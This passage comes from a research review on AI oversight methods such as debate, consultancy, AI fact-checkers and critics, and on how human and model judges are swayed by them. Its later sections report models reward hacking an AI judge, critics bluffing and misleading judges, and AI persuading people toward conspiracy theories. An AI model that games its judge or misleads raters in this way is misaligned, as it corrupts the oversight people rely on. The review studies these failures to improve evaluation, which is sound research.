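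Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.75% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference in a simple test (p of about 0.24). The changes in accuracy from before to after do differ significantly (p of about 0.03, without correction for multiple tests), but that comparison favors the group that started with lower accuracy.

As with the mainstream judges on COVID-19, debate had the advantage because fewer people abandoned right answers. In the consultancy group, 18 of the 41 people who started right (44%) changed to the wrong answer, compared with 11% in the debate group. Of the 39 who started wrong, 16 (41%) corrected themselves, slightly more than the 35% with debate. The result is more credible because two quite different experiments agree on it. An AI opponent seems to protect people from being misled by the other AI, but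 there is little evidence that it helps them correct more of the errors they started with.

### Panels, votes and group discussion

A developer could also ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues simulated this by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. When groups decided by majority, they were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Carro and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one person who is 95% sure can outvote two who are 40% and 45% sure. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

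These are the highest final accuracies in the experiment, and both gains are significant (p = 0.028). But voting makes the effect of a debate look larger than it is for individuals. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Majority accuracy is higher than individual accuracy, p, when p is more than one half, and lower when p is less. If a debate raises individual accuracy from 45% to 58%, majority accuracy rises from about 42.5% to 62%. The gain grows from 13 points to more than 19 because the votes are combined, without any judge learning more. This closely matches the data, in which individuals improved by 13 points and majority verdicts by 19.4.

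Weighting votes by confidence added little. The weighted vote was right for 47 of the 72 groups after the debate and the simple majority for 45, and weighting had given the same small advantage before the debate. Confident verdicts were more often right, though. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with the hidden stories, where human judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would then have fewer grades.

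No voting rule helps much when most of a panel shares the same mistake. Groups in which most members began with the false general belief rose from 19.4% to only 41.7% correct by majority vote, while groups with the opposite majority reached 83.3%. People recruited from one country or profession may well agree on a contested moral question, and the number of votes for an argument would then be weak evidence of its quality.

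Discussion among the judges did not help either. In one condition, small groups who had read the same debate discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. If developers want several opinions on a debate, these results favor collecting them separately.

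### Mixed results with model judges

Model judges cost less than people, so Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The table shows how the models performed without instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
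| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had more right answers to get wrong than mistakes to correct. This can explain only part of the results, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level and moved in opposite directions.

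The three small models at the bottom of the table were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when it read the true side's argument first and 42% when it read it second. The researchers ran every debate in both orders, which cancels this bias in the average but leaves the individual verdicts unreliable.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers also told some models to hold the true or the false general belief. When given the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told a model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view for strong reasons. A verdict may reflect how the model resolved that conflict. Rahman and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o judges imitating their human participants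 reached 78.5%, above the participants' own 70.1%. Carro and colleagues did not reproduce that advantage with their instructed judges.

Panels of models did not reliably repeat the success of human voting. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tended to switch to the majority view, whether or not it was right. The mixed panels also used different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the variety of models or of personas.

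### Factual beliefs and moral convictions

A moral conviction, like a firm factual belief, can cause the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. A rater who already thinks that doctors should spare patients needless worry may accept the hospital answer without examining its reasoning, much as a vaccine skeptic may accept a poor argument against vaccines. A single persuasive consultant might also shake a rater's sound moral judgment, as the consultants shook many correct judgments about COVID-19.

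Moral debates differ from factual ones when they change a person's view. Someone who comes to believe that Concorde never flew has plainly made a harmful reversal. But if someone who thought the hospital must tell the patient now thinks it may stay silent, nobody can count the change as harmful or beneficial without first settling the moral question. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized topics partly for this reason. They note that debates on subjective questions could show whether people's views shift, but not whether their judgment improves. Carro's 2025 experiment on subjective questions measured persuasion rather than improvement in judgment.

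Evidence also plays a different role in moral debates than in factual ones. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed has good reason to give up that belief on learning about Concorde. But a rater who believes that patients are owed the truth may accept every fact the debaters present and still reasonably hold that belief, which may even be the standard the rater should grade by. An experimenter can treat a stubborn prior belief as an obstacle to accuracy in a factual debate, but a persuasive AI that weakens a moral conviction might be correcting a prejudice or undermining a sound principle.

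The comparison works better if raters grade only the reasoning. People on both sides of the disclosure question could agree that the hospital answer's reasoning is flawed. In that task, a conviction resembles a factual prior belief, because it can stop a rater from noticing an error they would otherwise catch. An experimenter could first ask raters for their view of disclosure, as both belief studies did with their topics, and then compare false acceptance between raters who agree with the answer's conclusion and those who don't.

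The results on factual questions suggest that debate might mainly stop raters from abandoning correct grades when an AI argues against them, and do less for raters who accepted a flawed answer because they liked its conclusion. This is a guess, because the debaters in both experiments could supply facts that the judges lacked.

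## Fact-checkers given AI evidence, verdicts or opposing cases

A debater who tells a judge that Concorde carried passengers in 1976 gives the judge a fact and also pushes them toward one answer. Debate experiments can't easily show which of the two helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated them by building an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and showing different parts of its output to different groups of raters. Anyone who designs help for ethical grading faces a similar choice between giving raters evidence and giving them a verdict.

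### The sentences the AI was least sure about

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth. The AI fact-checker, itself a version of Gemini, took each sentence through five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
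2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted them.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this procedure 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of usable runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

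The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters recruited online were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdict for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so new sentences might show a smaller gain.)

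The 280 sentences are a hard test of AI help because the AI is worse at the task than the people it is meant to help.

### What each kind of help did

Jain and colleagues then formed ten new groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without AI help, one saw two opposing cases, and the other eight saw various combinations of the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. All raters could do their own research online, and the researchers warned the assisted groups in the instructions that the AI might be wrong.

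| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

A caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided raters, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which is also the figure that fits the two halves of the table's first row. (The 45% comes from the other two figures in its row.)

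Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But the study compared nine assisted groups with the unaided group, so there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ this much by luck.

The harm from verdicts is much better established. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did far better than unaided raters when the AI was right and far worse when it was wrong (p < 0.001 for the harm). Doing worse because the AI is wrong is called over-reliance. Every group also showed some under-reliance, which is failing to use AI help that is right, since none came close to 100% accuracy even when the AI's verdict was correct. Showing raters both the reasoning and the verdict reduced under-reliance the most but also caused the most over-reliance.

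Neither warnings nor financial incentives prevented this. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for scoring at least 80%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong.

### How good the AI has to be

Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often it is right. If the AI is right with probability q, a rater's expected accuracy is

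q × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

With the figures in the table, the reasoning and verdict are better than no help when q is above about 53%, but better than the quotations alone only when q is above about 74%. These thresholds hold only if raters would react the same way to easier sentences, and they may not. But Jain and colleagues found that some of the more leading kinds of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

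A developer can estimate q from labeled examples for factual sentences, but usually doesn't know it for ethical answers. The quotations did no harm in this experiment when the AI was wrong, so a developer could use them without knowing q.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar contrast with a different task. They gave 162 people a set of answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, and deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer, but its explanations sometimes disputed the answer instead.

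Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but acceptance rates did. People accepted 86.5% of the answers when they saw an explanation, 71.5% with the full article and 64.7% with the passages. Because 70% of the answers were right, we can estimate sensitivity (d') and the acceptance threshold (c) from these rates and the accuracy scores.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
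|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Retrieved passages | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.16 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same in all three groups. The explanation mainly made people more lenient, and they accepted wrong answers more than twice as often as people given the full article. An AI that argued against every answer would presumably make people stricter, like the critic that only raises doubts. Compared with the full article, the passages cut the average time per judgment from 46 seconds to 33.

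### Opposing cases that raters may have ignored

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, one way to counter over-reliance was to show participants two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This was in effect a debate with a single turn and no replies. It removed the over-reliance, but also the benefit when the AI was right.

Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both cases. Together, the cases were twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. If raters skipped the cases, the absence of harm is weak evidence that opposing arguments protect people who read them.

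A milder version is to show the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led, tested this on hard questions where the AI had little confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't fit the stricter meaning of the term well, because people did no worse than without help. The pattern does suggest that a second answer doesn't protect readers who take the first as the AI's verdict.

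### Practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments with raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without help, individual raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones, up from 67.3%.

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). It had made no significant difference overall with the less experienced raters. Skilled raters get more answers right on their own, which leaves fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and more right answers that it could lead them to change.

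Learning may not explain all of the improvement, because Jain and colleagues compared successive waves of raters, and weaker raters may have dropped out between waves. Their best result came from combining the AI's confident ratings with the majority votes of raters who saw quotations, which gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, and the raters who saw quotations could have taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the difference.

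People who practice with a persuasive AI may not improve. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), conversations with an AI improved people's judgments of news items by 21% at the time, but their unaided ability to spot false items fell by 15.3% over the study. An AI critic that helps new graders of ethical answers may therefore be useless or harmful a month later. A developer would need to test it again on experienced graders and compare them with an unaided group at the same stage.

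### Arguments for both answers

Raters who spend longer with opposing arguments may benefit more from them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, answered three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

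Each participant first guessed the answer and gave a probability. Half read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely, without using the internet, and gave a new probability.

Always accepting the model's own answer would have given 75% accuracy, which is harder to beat than the roughly 50% from always agreeing with the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues. This set-up is also closer to ordinary grading, where the model's answer is usually meant to be correct.

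Reading both arguments made people defer less. Recchia and colleagues measured deference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives the model's answer. The average shift toward that answer was 1.07 for people who had read the arguments and 1.60 for those who had not. These shifts would move someone who started at 50% to about 74% and 83%, respectively.

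Lower deference did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the improvement from first guess to final answer did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants in the two groups combined did worse than the model alone.

The results were more encouraging on questions the model had got wrong, where people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). But this analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. In a planned test, the arguments had no significant effect on how well people followed the model when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

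The model's inconsistency also makes the result harder to interpret. Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it said. A more consistent model would give participants fewer such chances to find the right answer.

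The arguments also worsened the match between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments were more confident in the model, and the model was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have cost them. (These scores are probably on a different scale from the COVID-19 ones. A group that was right 69% of the time and always completely certain would score 0.31 on the earlier formula, and these participants were less certain than that.)

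### Research that confirms the AI's answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

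The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%, though their scores varied widely and two beat all 106 other participants.

After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Most claims in a long answer may be true even if its conclusion is false, so someone who checks one of the true claims may then trust the whole answer more.

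The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. Some wrong answers may look right to anyone who searches for 20 minutes, even without seeing an AI's opinion first. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after their research. AI judges seem to have the same weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a false note, attributed to an authority, that had no bearing on the right verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had gathered decisive evidence themselves.

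Someone rating the hospital answer could make the same mistake. The answer relies on the claim that bad news causes distress, which is true and easy to confirm, but confirming it doesn't show that sparing someone distress is a way of respecting them.

### Evidence and verdicts in ethical grading

People readily adopt moral verdicts, with or without reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice for or against pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, then asked whether pushing was right. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. When the argument was removed, the figures were 77% and 23%, so a bare verdict had at least as much influence as a reasoned one. Grading someone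 else's reasoning is a different task from resolving a dilemma, but a label such as "flawed" at the top of a critique could have a similar effect.

The alternative is to show the rater evidence and hold back the verdict. In an ethical case, evidence would be anything that the rater can examine and that bears on whether the reasoning works. For the hospital answer, it might include:

- the exact step in question, from "respect for the patient" to "sparing them distress"
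- a survey, with its source, of whether patients want to hear about harmless errors
- a relevant fact that the answer leaves out, for instance that a patient might use the information to decide whether to stay at the hospital
- a parallel case, such as a bank that corrects a mistake in a customer's account and keeps quiet to spare the customer worry

Unlike a survey, the parallel case lets the rater apply the answer's reasoning somewhere else and see whether the result is acceptable. If the bank's silence seems disrespectful, the rater has a reason to doubt the step about respect, though the rater might also decide that hospitals and banks differ in a way that matters. A statement that the reasoning is weak, or that the critic is 90% confident, gives the rater no such case to examine.

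Critiques like those by CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, combine evidence with a verdict by pointing to a specific passage and labeling it faulty. A developer could test the effect of each by showing some raters only the passage and a parallel case, others only the verdict, and a third group both.

Evidence can also mislead, because an AI that has already reached a conclusion may choose material that favors it. Readers may also judge evidence by its appearance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied 208 people who were deciding whether to rely on an AI's fact-checks. Most opened both documents provided for every claim, so people will read evidence when it is a click away. But the documents did not name their sources, and some participants trusted them more when they contained numbers. A survey of patients could likewise get too much weight because it contains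 numbers.

Asking raters to commit to a grade before they see any help is sensible and shows which grades the help changed, but it doesn't reliably stop them from being swayed. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded a first estimate and still moved strongly toward the model's answer.

People who set the reference answers need even more protection from AI verdicts than ordinary raters do. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, a task with several reasonable answers. Those who saw an AI's suggested labels often adopted them. Using the resulting labels as the ground truth significantly raised the AI's measured performance, although the AI had not changed. If specialists read an AI critic's verdicts before deciding which moral arguments are flawed, the critic would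 look more accurate than it is.

Jain and colleagues give moral reasoning as a possible example of a subject without a good way to get ground truth. Their method requires ground truth, because they found over-reliance only by separating the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had judged incorrectly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were slightly more accurate overall than unaided raters (69.8% against 67.3%), so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the harm.

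## Critics and debaters that win by rhetoric

AI also writes the critiques, and a rater may accept one for the same bad reasons that lead people to accept a flawed answer. Suppose a sound answer tells a hospital to disclose its error because the patient can use the information to decide whether to stay there. A critic objects that this neglects nonmaleficence, the medical duty to do no harm. The objection sounds expert, but it doesn't explain how telling the patient would break that duty. A rater who mistakes the term for an argument will reject the answer, which an unaided rater might have accepted.

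AI critiques and debates may just add a second layer of persuasion to answers that are already persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' study, RLHF made models better at winning approval without making them right much more often, and the same could happen to a critic rewarded for convincing raters. Irving and colleagues relied on an opponent to expose misleading arguments. A lone critic has no opponent, and even in a debate, the judge has to recognize when the opponent has exposed a misleading argument.

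### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric moves people who hear both sides. The study used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had blamed most. The judges read the debate but not the story.

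Each side gave three speeches: one on the facts, one making the accusation and one rebutting the other side. The researchers first produced a plain debate for each story, then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. It made the speeches longer, filled them with specialist jargon, built them around the facts that the judge had read first (anchoring), or used common fallacies such as presenting two options as the only ones. The true side got the rhetoric as often as the false side. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 rewritten ones (four kinds of rhetoric, two sides and two versions), for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

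When the side that spoke first used the rhetoric, 66.9% of judges agreed with it, compared with 49.7% when its opponent used the rhetoric. The average shift toward the side using the rhetoric was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), half the difference between those two figures.

| Rhetorical change | Shift toward the altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer speeches | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
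| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single kind of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each. There is decent evidence of an overall shift (p = 0.002), but we can't tell from it which changes caused the shift. Fallacies matter most for grading moral reasoning, but they may have had no effect.

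### An opponent with a fixed script

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if the rhetoric moved at least one model toward the altered side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary debaters might sway people less. But training a critic to win would apply the same kind of selection many thousands of times, so the screening makes the test more relevant to critics trained that way.

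A more serious limitation is that nobody answered the rhetoric. The unaltered side's speeches came word for word from the plain debate, so that side could never point out that its opponent had offered a false choice or padded a weak case. Debate is supposed to work through such replies. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway judges even when the other side can respond, but in their experiment the other side responded only to the opponent's planned case and never to its wording. The result shows that hearing an opposing case is not enough to cancel rhetoric, but it provides little evidence about what happens when an opponent can attack the rhetoric directly.

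Judges also had little to go on in the debates. In the paper, they named the culprit only about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the plain debates. Judges who are nearly guessing are easier to sway. In the researchers' statistical model, rhetoric multiplies a side's odds of being picked by 1.44. If 90% of judges favored the right side to begin with, the same factor would shift the verdicts by only about 3 percentage points.

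The plain debates raise another doubt. In those, 70.8% of judges agreed with the side that spoke first, slightly more than the 66.9% who did so when that side used rhetoric. All of the visible gain came from giving rhetoric to the second speaker. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance, but the data don't establish that rhetoric helps a side that is already ahead. (The first speaker's lead may itself be an accident of the stories, because the order of the sides never changed within a story.)

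### Noticing the rhetoric

Judges were poor at spotting altered debates. After their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of those who had read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. The judges who named it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest of the group. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them from it, or they may have been readier to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the kind of rhetoric used reliably protected judges.

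Judges who relied on physical evidence were right more often. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. The 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In a story about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief, while an innocent colonel had a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence there were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16.

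This is weak evidence, because 53 of the 56 judges had read one of the two easiest stories, and on one of those two stories they did slightly worse than everyone else (63% against 76%). Attention to physical evidence didn't protect them from rhetoric either. In altered debates they sided with the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation. They may have relied on good evidence and still been swayed by whichever side presented it more impressively.

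### Persuasive skill can serve either side

Current models are very persuasive when they can argue freely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, a persuader argued for a position on a UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved their views about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. World championship debaters moved them 6 points less than AI, even though they had prepared and could win cash bonuses. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap to about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

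The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't prove that the claims made the AI more persuasive.

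Participants could hardly tell when the persuader was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The change in their views shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but this does little to protect grades, because a rater gives the grade minutes after reading the critique. The findings may still not apply to grading, because the participants were discussing politics and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

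A critic that clearly explains why sparing someone distress is different from respecting them will help a rater more than one that explains it badly. But a critic can also be fluent and list many points when it is wrong, so the same skill can make a false objection persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, although fact-checks classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as better than the arguments against them.

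In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. The rule gave the truth a clear advantage because the model had been supporting the theories partly with false claims. It would help less with moral critiques. Neither the hospital answer nor the complaint about nonmaleficence makes a false factual claim, so both could pass a fact-check.

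### Training against an opponent

Defenders of debate can reply that rhetoric should stop working once the opponent learns to answer it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave an early sign that this might work. Judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, though the models argued for assigned answers to questions about stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues instead let the model choose its own answer and tested whether an opponent keeps the model from learning to fool the judge.

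RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. A Gemini model practiced competition mathematics while a weaker Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether its final answers were right. The judge saw one of three things:

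- the answer alone
- the answer and a critique
- the answer, a critique and a rebuttal

One model played both the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the solver directly for correct answers.

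They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, however strict or lenient it is. The hypothetical rater of 100 answers from the signal detection example would score 0.35 without help, 0.59 with the discriminating critic and 0.30 with the critic that only spreads doubt. Kenton and colleagues treated a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

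### Results with a critic

When the judge saw only the answer, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The solver had learned to write for the judge instead of solving the problem. The judge's assessments also became shorter and more superficial.

With a critique, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7% and remained near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critique and training on the correct answers. The gain of 2 points is small. The absence of a decline matters more, because developers usually have no answer key for ethics, so they can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

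Part of the stability could come from slower learning, which might postpone reward hacking. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of the training examples taught the solver to answer. But slower learning wouldn't easily explain the higher peak. Both players also seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, so the solver was probably not just late in learning to fool the judge.

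The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal, which hadn't helped the normal judge, helped the weakened one. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with only the answer, and accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge produced answers nearly as accurate as those from training under the normal judge with a critique. A rater may therefore need to hear the reply to an objection only if they can't check the objection alone.

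### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every exchange, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that when another team trained debaters on easier mathematics, the answers became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

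The critic was still dishonest under the word limits. It found real gaps in the solutions but also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language in place of argument. With the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, and the judge often accepted its claims. Instructions made no lasting difference. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both ended up equally adversarial because they were rewarded for winning. A developer therefore can't rely on instructions to keep a critic fair while rewarding it for convincing the judge.

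In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. Knowing that an answer is wrong is apparently easier than getting a weaker judge to see it. This casts some doubt on the central assumption of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the judge's verdicts may simply have been too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

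Kenton and colleagues discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic if the pressure it creates leads to better answers. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. In one test, they told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were less reliable, but the answers still became about as accurate as in normal debate training.

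That defense doesn't apply to grading. When a person uses critiques to grade an answer, a false one that convinces them makes them reject a sound answer, and no later training corrects that grade.

### From mathematics to moral reasoning

Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with Kenton and colleagues', because an opposing debater can make a judge harder to exploit without making the judge immune. But neither experiment tested the case that matters for ethical grading, in which people read moral arguments from a critic that has learned to win and an opponent that has learned to answer it.

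Mathematics is also well suited to debate because a judge can often work through a disputed step and find out who is right. Kenton and colleagues warn that without such an objective check, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Their judge was also an AI, whose weaknesses may differ from a person's.

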